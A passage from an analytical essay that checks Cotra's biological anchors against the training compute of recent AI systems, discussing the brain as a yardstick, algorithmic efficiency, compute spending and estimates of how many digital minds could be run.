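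Developers have exceeded the lifetime anchor, as Cotra stated it, many times over without producing AGI, so it was too low for the methods they have used. The short-horizon anchor looks much better, at least for systems that can do a large part of people's intellectual work.

Alexander instead concludes that the short-horizon anchor must be wrong because, he says, AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and were close to managing day-long ones in early 2026. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is how long a learner waits for feedback during training, while his is how long a task the finished system can do. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with feedback at every step, can now do work that takes a person hours. That suggests that long tasks don't always require long training examples, which favours the lower anchors.

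### Vindication or coincidence

Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and before 2020 nobody could have ruled out most of that range. Yet the models that came to rival experts at much intellectual work used at most about 100 times as much computing as a person's brain does while growing up. If the brain were irrelevant, they might have needed a million times more.

There are several reasons not to give this much weight. Training compute has been growing so fast that it had to pass the brain's lifetime compute at some point. At 4.3-fold a year, it takes more than six years to go from a hundredth of that figure to a hundred times it, so any leading model from that period would have come within a factor of 100. The timing does support the brain as a yardstick, because AI became so much more capable during those particular years.

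The comparison is also imprecise. Carlsmith's range puts a person's lifetime compute between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could have used anywhere from the same amount as a person to 10,000 times as much. The totals look similar partly by coincidence, because language models are trained on far more text than people read but use far less compute on each word.

The amount of compute needed also changes as algorithms improve, so whether the anchor seems right depends on when someone checks it. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years developers will be able to repeat today's results with 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as lifetime compute. A few years later, they would need less than that.

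The cost of a final training run also excludes most of what a company spends on computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $67 million, less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but some pays for experiments that researchers use to decide what to train, which the final run leaves out much as lifetime compute leaves out evolution.

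The match shows that the brain was a useful yardstick for the computing used to train early, very capable systems, probably to within two or three orders of magnitude. A forecast based on the evolution anchor would have been much further off. The match does not support the idea that the brain sets a floor, since the computing needed for any given result has fallen every year.

### How people use the brain figure now

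Forecasters still use estimates of the brain's computing power when they have nothing better. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025 to study how AI might automate work, starts from such an estimate and adjusts it upward. The upward adjustment makes sense for the first systems that can do a job, which may well be less efficient than a person, but it makes less sense for later ones because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller models.

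*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the figure to estimate how many digital minds there could be. It divides a supply of computing by the amount one mind needs, so all the uncertainty about the brain carries over to the answer. A group of data centres with 10²¹ FLOP/s could run a million minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. At the ends of Carlsmith's range, the same machines could run 100 million minds or only 10,000. An error of that size shifts a forecast date by only a few years, because computing grows rapidly, but it changes a count of minds by the full factor.
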